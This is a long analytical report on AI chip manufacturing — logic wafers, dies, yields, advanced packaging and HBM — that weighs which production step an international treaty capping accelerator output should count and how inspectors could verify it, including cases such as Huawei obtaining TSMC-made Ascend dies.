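# Which manufacturing step to count for AI chips: wafers, dies, advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory

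## How an AI chip is made and what it means to count one step

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor package built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's B300 or Google's TPU. The largest models need many thousands of accelerators working together, so governments could limit AI development with a treaty that caps how many accelerators the world makes. Such a treaty needs a controlled quantity, which inspectors count and the parties promise to keep below an agreed number. The four obvious candidates are the silicon wafers that carry the processor circuits, the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) cut from those wafers, the advanced packages that join dies to memory, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself.

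Counting production instead of use has a precedent in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Chlorofluorocarbons and other ozone-depleting chemicals were in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning baths owned by many millions of people. Inspecting them all would have been impossible, but only a few firms made the chemicals. The protocol therefore limits each country's production and consumption. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so the figures come from factories and customs posts. It also weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential. AI chips also have few makers and many users, and the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on there being few makers. The analogy is loose in one respect, because chips differ from one another far more than tonnes of the same chemical do.

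### One accelerator, from blank wafer to rack

Each Blackwell GPU, a data-centre processor from the generation that Nvidia launched in 2024, has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Nvidia runs no chip factories. It hires other firms for wafer fabrication, packaging, assembly and testing, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, now produces some of the dies near Phoenix, Arizona. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* traces the route those dies take.

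A blank silicon disc 300 mm across enters the Phoenix fab, or chip factory. Over the following weeks, machines lay down, pattern and etch one layer after another until the disc carries a grid of complete circuits. TSMC then has a finished wafer holding a few dozen large dies, which are still joined together and some of which are defective.

The wafer then travels about 7,000 miles to Taiwan, where TSMC has all its capacity for the kind of packaging Blackwell needs. Testers probe each die and a saw cuts the wafer apart, leaving only good dies and scrap to count. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI hardware, assumes that testing and cutting take one to four weeks. It also assumes that a GPU enters Nvidia's inventory when Nvidia takes delivery of the logic dies from TSMC, before packaging begins. A die can therefore belong to Nvidia in the accounts while it is still in a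 TSMC building, so an inspector relying on balance sheets could get its location wrong.

The memory is made elsewhere, in South Korea, Taiwan or Japan. Memory makers also start with blank wafers, which they turn into DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Hsu (2025), a slide deck with data from the market research firm TrendForce, describes the next steps. The maker etches vertical holes into the silicon and fills them with copper, adds wiring and solder bumps, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds it thin from the back, and puts bumps on that side too. It then stacks the memory dies on a buffer die, which handles communication with the processor, and moulds the stack in resin.

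Makers bond the layers either by pressing and heating each one in turn at over 300°C, which is slow and stresses the silicon, or by melting the solder in an oven at a lower temperature and filling the gaps with moulding compound. For HBM4, the generation after Blackwell's, TrendForce (2025) describes memory makers turning to foundries, which make logic chips to order, for the buffer die (also called the base die). An HBM4 stack therefore contains a foundry-made die before it is packaged into an accelerator.

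A finished HBM stack is a separate product that one firm can sell to another. Nvidia buys memory from all three big makers, and Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up about half (30% to 70%) of the GPU-related raw materials on Nvidia's books. A chip designer can therefore own HBM without having logic dies to attach it to.

Packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM. Blackwell uses a version of CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), TSMC's advanced packaging process. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes an earlier version with the same order of main steps. TSMC starts with another blank silicon wafer, on which it makes copper wiring and vertical connections but no transistors. This is the interposer, the thin layer of wiring that connects the chips. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on it, an oven melts the solder, and resin fills the gaps and covers the top. TSMC then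 grinds the interposer down to about a tenth of a millimetre, cuts the wafer into individual packages, and mounts each one on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board.

The word "wafer" can mean a logic wafer, a memory wafer or an interposer wafer. When analysts quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, they mean interposer wafers.

If the packaging fails, Epoch AI counts both the logic dies and the memory inside as scrap. A package that passes its final test is a finished accelerator, which contract manufacturers such as Foxconn (Hon Hai) and Wistron build into trays and racks. Nvidia carries finished accelerators in its own inventory, but Epoch AI notes that Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold their finished chips, so the chips don't appear on the two companies' balance sheets.

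A lot of hardware can be unfinished or unsold at any one time. In January 2026, Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at manufacturing cost across all its products. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 70% of the unfinished GPUs had already entered packaging. The rest had used logic wafers but not packaging or memory, so they would appear in a count of wafers but not in a count of packages.

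### The time between steps

Epoch AI needed to date each step in order to compare chip sales with component supply. Its assumptions, in weeks before the finished accelerator ships, are these:

| Event | Central assumption | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer leaves the fab complete | 10 weeks | 8–14 weeks |
| HBM goes into a package | 8 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Chip enters the CoWoS line | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks |

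These working figures come from industry sources. Nobody outside the firms has measured them for a particular accelerator, and Epoch AI expects them to vary by chip, designer and quarter.

The table also leaves out the longest stage, the time a logic wafer spends in the fab, which averages about 12 weeks across the industry and takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. With the ten weeks above, an advanced logic wafer enters the fab about 24 to 30 weeks before the accelerator ships. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a compatible range for chips in general, from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months. TrendForce (2024) put HBM at more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, so production of the memory wafers probably starts at about the same time as the logic wafers or somewhat earlier.

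These lags matter for a treaty. If the parties froze new logic wafer starts on 1 January, accelerators would keep shipping at the old rate until at least mid-June, and perhaps the end of July, because their wafers would already have been started. A freeze on chips entering packaging would affect shipments by about the end of February. With steady output, about a fifth of the accelerators shipped each year (ten weeks' worth out of fifty-two) come from logic wafers that the fab completed the year before. An inspector at the fab and another at the loading dock could therefore count the same chips honestly and report different totals for the year.

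### Capacity, starts and finished units

"Output" is a slippery word in this industry, and published figures switch between several meanings of it, sometimes within a sentence.

*Capacity* is the most a plant could make in a given period. TSMC reports that its plants could process more than 17 million wafers in 2025, counted as 12-inch equivalents, so a smaller wafer counts as a fraction of one. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts shipments that year at 15.02 million, at most 88% of capacity. Both figures cover every kind of chip TSMC makes, old and new, so they cannot be used to work out how much capacity was unused on the advanced lines that make AI chips.

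Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* defines utilization as the percentage of available capacity in use at a given time. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) describes anything above 80% as "full" utilization over the long term, but during the chip shortage fabs ran above 95% from December 2020 onwards. Going from 80% to 95% yields nearly a fifth more output from the same buildings and machines, and a treaty that capped only capacity would still allow that increase. But a sudden undeclared jump in capacity is hard to arrange, because capacity consists of large equipment in large buildings and a new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build.

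A *wafer start* is a blank wafer entering production. Counting starts gives the earliest warning, about half a year before shipment. But identifying which product a blank wafer will become requires the fab's own records, and the number of good chips it will yield is still unknown. Epoch AI estimates that yields at advanced nodes typically range from 50% to 85%. Yields fall as dies get larger. A wafer with space for 60 large dies could yield 30 good ones or 51, enough for 15 or 25 accelerators at two dies each.

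Capacity and actual production are also easy to confuse, because both can be expressed in wafer starts. Tom's Hardware quotes an Intel executive saying that the company's Fab 52 in Arizona is capable of more than 10,000 wafer starts per week. We cannot infer from this how many wafers Intel actually starts there. We can infer even less about the number of good dies, since Intel does not expect the process to reach industry-standard yields until early 2027.

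A *finished good unit* is one that has come out of a given step and passed its test: a complete wafer, a working die, a working stack or a working package. Of the three counts, this one is closest to what matters for a treaty, but it is available last. It must include unsold units. When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, 600,000 to 700,000 H20s were stranded in inventory, according to Epoch AI. A count based on sales would have missed them, even though making them had used wafers, memory and packaging. Reuters reported that Nvidia had a similar number of H200s, a more powerful chip, in stock at the end of that year.

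Even careful analysts have to mix these meanings, because firms disclose different things about different steps. Epoch AI dates logic wafers by when they are completed, because it infers them from TSMC's revenue on shipped wafers. It measures packaging as line capacity, because that is what industry analysts report, and it measures HBM in dollars. When such a dataset shows AI firms using less than 100% of the world's packaging supply, the remainder may be idle machines, untracked buyers or error in the estimate. Outside analysts mostly cannot tell which, though a treaty inspector with access to the plants could.

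### Four tests for a countable step

The chapters on each candidate ask the same four questions of it.

*Concentration* is how few firms carry out the step. Fewer firms mean fewer negotiations and fewer points to monitor. The number of plants also matters because inspectors visit plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chips at fewer than 20. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that monitoring is feasible with so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers, and that the parties could still halt production if monitoring failed. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside whether the countries that host the plants would agree.

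*Concealment* is how hard it would be to do the step in secret. A cheat could run a secret plant or report false figures from a declared one. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the fabs would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. They add that the barrier weakens if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Their argument is about fabs and does not necessarily apply to packaging plants. It also does not show how an inspector would catch a declared plant that under-reports its yield.

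*Substitution* is how easily a producer could replace the counted thing with something uncounted and still get the computing power. The replacement might be an older manufacturing process, different memory or another firm's packaging. Patel and colleagues reported in 2023 that the packaging companies ASE and Amkor had already done work similar to CoWoS, using interposers from a foundry such as UMC. A treaty that counted CoWoS by name would have missed those packages.

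*Tracking* is how closely the count follows AI computing power. It depends on what share of the counted units goes into AI. Leading-edge logic wafers also become processors for smartphones and PCs, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out, so their number could rise in a year when AI computing power did not. Tracking also depends on how much computing each unit delivers, which changes with every new chip design.

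A narrow definition usually improves tracking but makes substitution easier. A rule that counted only packages with eight or more HBM stacks would exclude every phone processor, but a chip designer could avoid it by using seven stacks.

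## Counting leading-edge wafers

The parties to a treaty must agree which wafers are leading-edge before anyone can count them. Chipmakers sort their processes into nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology labelled in nanometres. The label doesn't give the physical size of everything on the chip, and it can mislead. For example, Nvidia's B200 and B300 are marketed as "4 nm" chips, but their process belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family. A treaty would have to list the processes it covers by name or define them by something measurable, such as transistor density, and the parties would have to revise the definition whenever a firm introduced a new process.

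An inspector would count either wafer starts or completed wafers in each listed process. The two totals will differ because some wafers break or are spoiled during production. Capacity is a poor substitute for either count. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expect TSMC's 3 nm lines to run at more than 100% of their capacity in the second half of 2026. They add that TSMC is moving some of the work on 3 nm wafers to other fabs to make room. A single wafer can therefore pass through two fabs, and inspectors who added up each fab's total might count it twice. Tracking individual wafers by serial number would be more reliable.

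### Estimating wafers from revenue

Outsiders have no such access. TSMC publishes a total for all nodes together, which was 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026 according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), but most of those wafers carry older kinds of chip. TSMC also publishes each node's share of its wafer revenue, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the number of wafers for that node.

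The last quarter of 2025 shows how this works. TSMC reported that 3 nm wafers brought in 28% of its wafer revenue, or $8.01 billion. Epoch AI divides this by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, then divides again by TSMC's assumed 90% share of world capacity:

- $8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000 wafers from TSMC
- 400,000 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 445,000 wafers worldwide

For the 5 nm family, the same calculation with revenue of $10.08 billion and a price of $17,500 per wafer gives 576,000 wafers from TSMC and 640,000 worldwide. The world therefore made roughly 1.1 million wafers at these two nodes in three months.

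The revenue figure is the most certain part of the estimate. TSMC rounds its percentages, but rounding could shift the 3 nm result by only about 7,000 wafers either way. The price adds far more uncertainty, since Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000 per wafer gives 364,000 to 471,000 TSMC wafers. The 90% share is even less certain. Epoch AI took it from analysts whose figure may include 7 nm capacity, so it also tries 85% and 95%. The last step adds 45,000 wafers for other firms based only on this assumed share.

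SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put TSMC's 3 nm shipments for the same quarter at 385,000 wafers, 4% below Epoch AI's number. The gap was wider earlier in the year, at 13% in the first quarter and 11% in the third. Epoch AI suspects the gap comes from its use of a fixed price, because real prices vary with the customer, the order and the version of the process. Dividing TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer counts gives an average price of about $20,800 in the fourth quarter, well within Epoch AI's price range, but about $22,650 in the first quarter, above the top of that range. So either wafers cost more in early 2025 than Epoch AI's range allows, or SemiAnalysis's count was too low.

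The method has become less reliable in 2026 because prices are changing. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC had raised its 3 nm capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter, and that it planned to raise prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. In the third quarter, TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion, and 3 nm accounted for 33% of its wafer revenue. If wafers brought in about 87% of total revenue, as they did a year earlier, 3 nm brought in roughly $13.4 billion. That would be 670,000 wafers at $20,000 each, or more than 220,000 a month. At $23,000 each, it would be about 195,000 a month. Both estimates are above the capacity that TechNode reported a few months before. TSMC may have added capacity, run its factories above their rated capacity or charged even more, and we can't tell which from its revenue. A government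 that used this method to check compliance with a treaty could mistake a price rise for a violation.

### Who owns the fabs

Wafers do well on the first of the four tests, concentration. TSMC has about nine-tenths of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, and most of its 3 nm production is at one site, the Fab 18 complex in southern Taiwan. Chiam and colleagues name only two competitors, Samsung and Intel.

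It is much less clear how much those two make at the leading edge. Published market shares usually combine all nodes. Taipei Times (2024), for example, reported TrendForce figures that gave Samsung 9.3% of the foundry market and China's SMIC 6.0% in the third quarter of 2024, but much of that was older technology. Intel's claimed capacity for Fab 52 comes to at least 43,000 wafers a month, or a quarter of TSMC's reported 3 nm capacity. If Intel filled the fab, TSMC would be unlikely to have a 90% share.

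The shortage at TSMC also gives its customers a reason to look elsewhere. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. In *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, Wang (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, calling Samsung's aim of catching up within ten years "totally a pipe dream", since it had set the same goal 20 years ago. Wei has an interest in saying so, but a treaty doesn't depend on his being right, because even if Samsung and Intel took a third of the market between them, inspectors would still have only three companies to deal with at these nodes. The number of fabs is growing faster than the number of firms. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC has 20 under construction, 13 of them in Taiwan.

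SMIC, the fourth firm, makes chips at the 7 nm class, so whether it counts depends on the definition. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) estimated its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027. Patel and colleagues called the estimate conservative. SemiAnalysis made these forecasts a year ago. It also supplied the wafer count above and employs Chiam and colleagues, so much of what outsiders know about leading-edge wafers rests on one company's private models.

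New entrants are rare largely because chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Anyone building a competitive 3 nm fab has to buy from ASML, so inspectors could track its deliveries as well as the wafers. A newcomer would also have to wait for delivery. Wei told reporters in June 2026 that even TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips.

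EUV is more of an economic barrier than a physical one, though. SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips without it. Patel and colleagues write that ASML's older NXT:1980 machines can make chips at that node and probably finer ones, if someone accepts or subsidises slow production and many defective chips. A government racing to build AI might well do so. The barrier would weaken further if China developed its own working EUV machine, and a treaty that relied on ASML's monopoly would then have to cover Chinese toolmakers too.

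### Could a country hide a fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that covert fabs cannot yet make frontier AI chips because of the size and complexity involved. They don't give a minimum size, and their arguments from size and complexity are not equally reliable.

The argument from size is the weaker of the two, because a secret fab could be much smaller than a commercial one. Commercial fabs are enormous because that makes each chip cheaper, and a government with a secret fab would care less about cost. At ten accelerators per wafer, a line processing 1,000 wafers a month, less than 1% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity, would make enough dies for 120,000 accelerators a year. The government would also need memory and packaging to finish them.

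Complexity is harder to avoid, because even a small line needs nearly the full set of tools and people who know how to run them. Given the usual construction time for a fab and about half a year from wafer start to shipment, the first illegal accelerators would appear roughly two to two and a half years after construction began. That estimate assumes the process works immediately, which new processes rarely do.

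Other countries would have those years to notice the building, its power supply, its equipment orders and its recruitment. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a covert fab to remain easier to find than a covert data centre. They write that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, but may miss smaller ones. If AI comes to need less computing power, they think covert data centres will evade inspectors before covert fabs do. They also recommend tracking chipmaking equipment, which would make a covert fab harder to equip.

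Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, owns and operates a network of fabs through shell companies. They estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also cite reports that these fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. When they wrote, however, SMIC was still making all of the high-volume Huawei chips produced in Chinese fabs.

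The case supports Koopmanschap and Barten on detection, since analysts found the fabs from their construction and equipment purchases even though Huawei obscured who owned them. Measuring output is much harder, because knowing that a fab exists doesn't reveal how many wafers it processes or how many of the chips work. Inspectors would need to go inside to find out. Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely even for finished products. Patel and colleagues estimated that it would produce 805,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and rejected a reported figure of 200,000.

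Equipment records would help them only partly. Chinese firms stockpiled years' worth of tools before American export controls took effect, according to Patel and colleagues, and Japan and the Netherlands have often matched those controls six months late or not at all. Huawei has also created a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools. A treaty would therefore start with a large amount of equipment already in place and no complete list of its locations.

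### Where to draw the line between nodes

The Ascend accelerators are also the best evidence that older nodes can replace newer ones. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 of these 7 nm-class chips in 2024. A treaty that counted only wafers at 5 nm and below would have missed all of them.

Moving the line to 7 nm would bring them in, along with many other chips. Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı* reports that 7 nm made up 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $4 billion. At the 5 nm price of $17,500 per wafer, this would mean about 230,000 wafers in the quarter. The real number is probably higher, because 7 nm wafers normally cost less. SMIC would add another 180,000 if it reached its forecast capacity and filled it. Much of this production has nothing to do with AI. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small part of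 its advanced capacity, because small phone processors were better business than large AI dies with poor yields.

But SMIC could change that allocation quickly. Patel and colleagues calculate that less than 10% of its advanced capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies, and that the full capacity would produce tens of millions a year. A treaty that left out 7 nm would therefore miss a lot of capacity that could be used for AI chips, but including it would put inspectors in many more fabs, where they would mostly monitor ordinary chips.

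New designs also combine dies from several nodes in a single accelerator. Chiam and colleagues report that AMD's MI400 will use 2 nm wafers for its main computing dies and 3 nm wafers for supporting dies. Some 3 nm wafers are also used for memory. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) lists the base dies of HBM stacks among the products behind TSMC's 3 nm expansion. Even a correct count of the wafers at each node therefore doesn't give the number of accelerators.

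### Phones, PCs and AI on the same wafers

The main weakness of a wafer count is that a wafer at the start of the line could become almost any kind of chip. Apple uses 3 nm wafers for iPhones and Macs, Qualcomm and MediaTek use them for other phones, and Intel buys them for PC processors. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators from the four largest American designers used only about a tenth of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. A count of those wafers would mostly have followed the market for phones and computers.

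That is changing quickly in 2026, because AI chips are moving to 3 nm at the same time. Nvidia is moving from Blackwell, made in the 5 nm family, to Rubin, made at 3 nm. Google's and Amazon's newest chips are also made at 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues model AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

The two estimates cover different chips and nodes, and the 2027 figure is a forecast, so they don't show that AI's share has risen sixfold in a year. Epoch AI counted only accelerators, across two nodes. Chiam and colleagues counted one node and included the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres need. They left out Blackwell, which they expect to outsell Rubin in 2026, so their count omits most of Nvidia's production for that year.

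TSMC's accounts show a similar shift, though less precisely. The 3 nm share of its wafer revenue rose from 23% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 33% a year later. Over the same period, Dünya reports, high-performance computing rose from 57% to 68% of its revenue and smartphones fell from 30% to 21%. High-performance computing is a wider category than AI (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Analysts quoted in MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026) expected Nvidia to provide about 22% of TSMC's revenue in 2026 and Apple about 18%.

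AI's share of a node's output determines how much AI chip production could grow under a cap on wafers. If the parties froze 3 nm output when AI had 60% of it, AI production could still grow by two-thirds by displacing every phone and PC chip. If they froze it when AI had 86%, AI production could grow by about 16%. The cap becomes tighter as AI takes over the node, but phone makers are already moving to 2 nm, and AI chips are following them. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share of TSMC's leading node will fall from nearly 100% at 3 nm to below half at 2 nm.

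A production line can switch from phone chips to AI chips without much difficulty because both use the same node and largely the same machines, with different masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Chiam and colleagues expected smartphones to use 437,000 wafers at 3 nm in 2026. They estimated that giving 5% of those wafers to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7 chips. Giving 25% would allow about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs, if memory and packaging were available.

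TSMC can also move capacity between nodes. It is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers, according to TechSoda, and it shares capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. A separate limit for each node would therefore require inspectors to check what a line is making now, not only what it was built to make.

Market forces would make the problem worse. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC already gives AI customers priority over makers of consumer electronics, because AI chips earn it more and demand for them is growing faster. If a treaty cut the total number of wafers, phone makers would probably lose theirs first. Governments would have to cut deeply into consumer electronics, which nobody wanted to restrict, before they reduced AI production at all.

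To count only the wafers that will become AI chips, an inspector needs to know what is on each wafer, and a customer's word is not enough. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, in violation of American export controls. A count of declared AI wafers could have missed these dies if the customer lied and nobody examined them, whereas a count of all 7 nm wafers would have included them whoever the customer claimed to be.

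## Counting logic dies

A finished die has only one purpose, unlike a blank wafer. Inspectors who count dies can therefore leave out phone and PC processors, and producers could not evade a cap on AI dies by taking wafers from phone makers.

Size is the easiest way to tell an AI die from a phone die, but it isn't enough on its own. The logic die in Nvidia's H100 data-centre processor measures 814 mm², close to the maximum of about 858 mm² that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. A phone processor measures around 100 mm². But AMD's MI300X accelerator spreads its computing over eight dies of roughly 115 mm² each.

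Inspectors could settle such cases by examining the die's circuitry. Most of an AI die consists of repeated blocks that multiply large tables of numbers, whereas a phone processor also needs circuits for the camera and the display. These differences appear in the layout file that the fab uses to make its masks. An inspector who examined that file once could classify the design and then count every die printed with those masks, whatever name the customer gave the product. Chip designers would resist sharing the file because it is among their most valuable secrets, but a coarse map of the die might be enough.

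### When to count

When a wafer is finished, the fab knows how many dies it has printed but not how many work. It finds out at wafer test, when probes touch each die in turn. The test machine stores the results as a map, so the records identify each die by its wafer's serial number and its position on the wafer. Wafer test is the best time to count because the map shows both the good dies and the failures.

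Dies are harder to identify once a saw has cut the wafer apart, because the masks print the same pattern repeatedly and neighbouring dies look identical. Many designs include tiny fuses into which the tester can burn a wafer number and position, and a treaty could make such fuses compulsory. Without them, an inspector could tell a loose die's design but not which wafer it came from, so a cheat could swap the die for one from an undeclared batch.

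Inspectors could also count dies when they are shipped to the packaging plant. But wafers often travel whole, as Blackwell wafers do from Phoenix to Taiwan, and in that case the shipping papers list the number of wafers rather than dies. The treaty would have to specify which site tests the dies and reports the count.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

Outsiders who don't have the fab's records can estimate the number of dies on a wafer with a standard formula:

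N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here *d* is the usable diameter of the wafer and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. This gives too high a number because rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, which leaves incomplete dies at the rim. The second term, the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, corrects for this.

For a die the size of the H100's on a 300 mm wafer, Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm is unusable, which leaves a diameter of 294 mm:

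- 67,887 mm² ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 83.4
- 924 mm ÷ 40.3 mm ≈ 22.9
- 83.4 − 22.9 ≈ 60 dies

At yields of 50% to 85%, about 30 to 51 of these dies would work. The same wafer would hold about 610 phone processors of 100 mm².

The formula is approximate because it assumes square dies and ignores the narrow lanes where the saw cuts. For Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has a computing die of 665.61 mm², it gives 77. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives roughly 80. An inspector inside the fab wouldn't need either estimate, because the masks and exposure settings determine the exact number.

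### Why large dies fail more often

Manufacturing defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. CSIS compares two products that TSMC made on its 7 nm process at about the same time and with similar defect rates. About 41.5% of Nvidia's GPU dies had no defect, compared with more than 90% of Apple's A12 phone processors.

The simplest mathematical model of yield fits these figures well. If a wafer has *D* defects per square centimetre and a die has an area of *A* square centimetres, the share of dies without a defect is:

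Y = e^(−AD)

Nvidia's die in that generation measured 826 mm², and a yield of 41.5% means it had 0.88 defects on average. Apple's die was a tenth of the size, so it would have had about 0.09 defects on average, which gives a yield of 92%.

The model is less accurate for SMIC. CSIS estimates that SMIC's yield for the Ascend 910B is about 20%, so only about 16 of the 80 dies on a wafer are fully functional. At the defect rate this implies, the model predicts a yield of 79% for a 100 mm² phone processor, but CSIS gives 50% to 70% for SMIC's phone processors. Real defects tend to cluster, and some designs tolerate them better than others, so an inspector couldn't calculate a fab's yield for AI chips from its yield for phone chips with much confidence.

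Designers can raise the yield by making their dies smaller. Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm², while the older 910C has two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. If SMIC's defect rate hasn't changed, the two formulas together give about 52 good dies per wafer at the new size, compared with 16 at the old one. The total area of working silicon nearly doubles for the same number of wafers.

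A cap on the number of dies would instead encourage larger dies, because a 400 mm² die would use up as much of a country's allowance as an 800 mm² one. Designers would choose the larger die and accept the lower yield.

### Yields are trade secrets

Chipmakers rarely publish their yields, because customers could use them to work out what a chip costs to make and rivals could use them to judge how well a process is going. Epoch AI has to estimate die sizes and yields from public specifications and from analyst and press reports.

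Yield estimates can differ widely. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to roughly 40%, while CSIS's industry sources said it was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included dies that work but perform below specification. SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. If it had used them all for Ascend, which CSIS considers unlikely, it would have printed 4 million dies a month, of which 800,000 would have been good at a 20% yield and 1.6 million at a 40% yield.

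A dishonest fab could exploit this secrecy. Suppose it gets 42 good dies from each 60-die wafer but reports only 30. On a line that processes 10,000 wafers a month, it could divert 120,000 dies monthly, enough for 60,000 accelerators with two dies each. Its wafer count would still be correct. To catch this, inspectors would need the test results for each wafer. They would also have to retest some of the rejected dies themselves and watch the fab destroy the rest.

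### When one die is not one chip

A die with a defect is often still worth selling. The H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells versions with 132 or 114 of them switched on. If a defect ruins one block, Nvidia can switch that block off and sell the die. The share of dies it can sell is therefore much higher than the share without defects.

In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, Shilov writes that most of Huawei's newer Ascend parts also ship with some computing elements disabled. CSIS says that demand for Huawei's degraded chips is low, which is consistent with Shilov's claim if Huawei's normal specification already allows for some disabled elements.

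A treaty would need its own definition of a good die, such as a minimum number of working blocks. A maker that chose its own pass mark could set it high, record usable dies as failures and package them later.

Many accelerators also contain more than one logic die, and some of those dies do no computing. According to Tom's Hardware, the original Ascend 910 of 2019 contained one computing die, one input/output die, four HBM stacks and two dummy dies. An inspector who counted every die outside the memory stacks would get four, although only one of them does the AI computing.

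Even specialists can disagree about how many computing dies a chip has. Shilov writes that the Ascend 910C has one and that TSMC was not involved. CSIS, Epoch AI and XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* all say that it has two, and later examinations found that TSMC had made them. Two million dies would be enough for two million accelerators if each used one die, but only one million if each used two.

News reports also cause confusion by switching between dies and chips. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two per chip, the 910Cs alone would use about 1.2 million of those dies.

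Wafer-scale chips are the extreme case. Cerebras doesn't cut its wafers into separate dies. Its WSE-3 is a single square piece of silicon of 46,225 mm², nearly as large as a 300 mm wafer allows. Spare cores let the chip work even when defects disable others. A count of dies would give the WSE-3 the same weight as one H100 die, which has less than a fiftieth of its area.

| Accelerator | Computing dies | Area of each (mm²) | Total area (mm²) |
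|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 814 | 814 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | about 115 | about 920 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | about 665 | about 1,330 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2 | about 400 | about 800 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1 | 46,225 | 46,225 |

The parties could avoid most of these problems by counting the total area of working computing dies. Designers would gain nothing by splitting a die or merging several into one, and a WSE-3 would count as about 57 H100s. Area is still a poor measure of computing power, since a square millimetre at 3 nm provides more of it than one at 7 nm.

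### Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies

The best evidence of how dies can escape a count is the Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC despite American export controls. TSMC made these dies in 2023 and 2024, after the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. At the time of the cutoff, TSMC was making the computing die for the first Ascend.

Huawei got them through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

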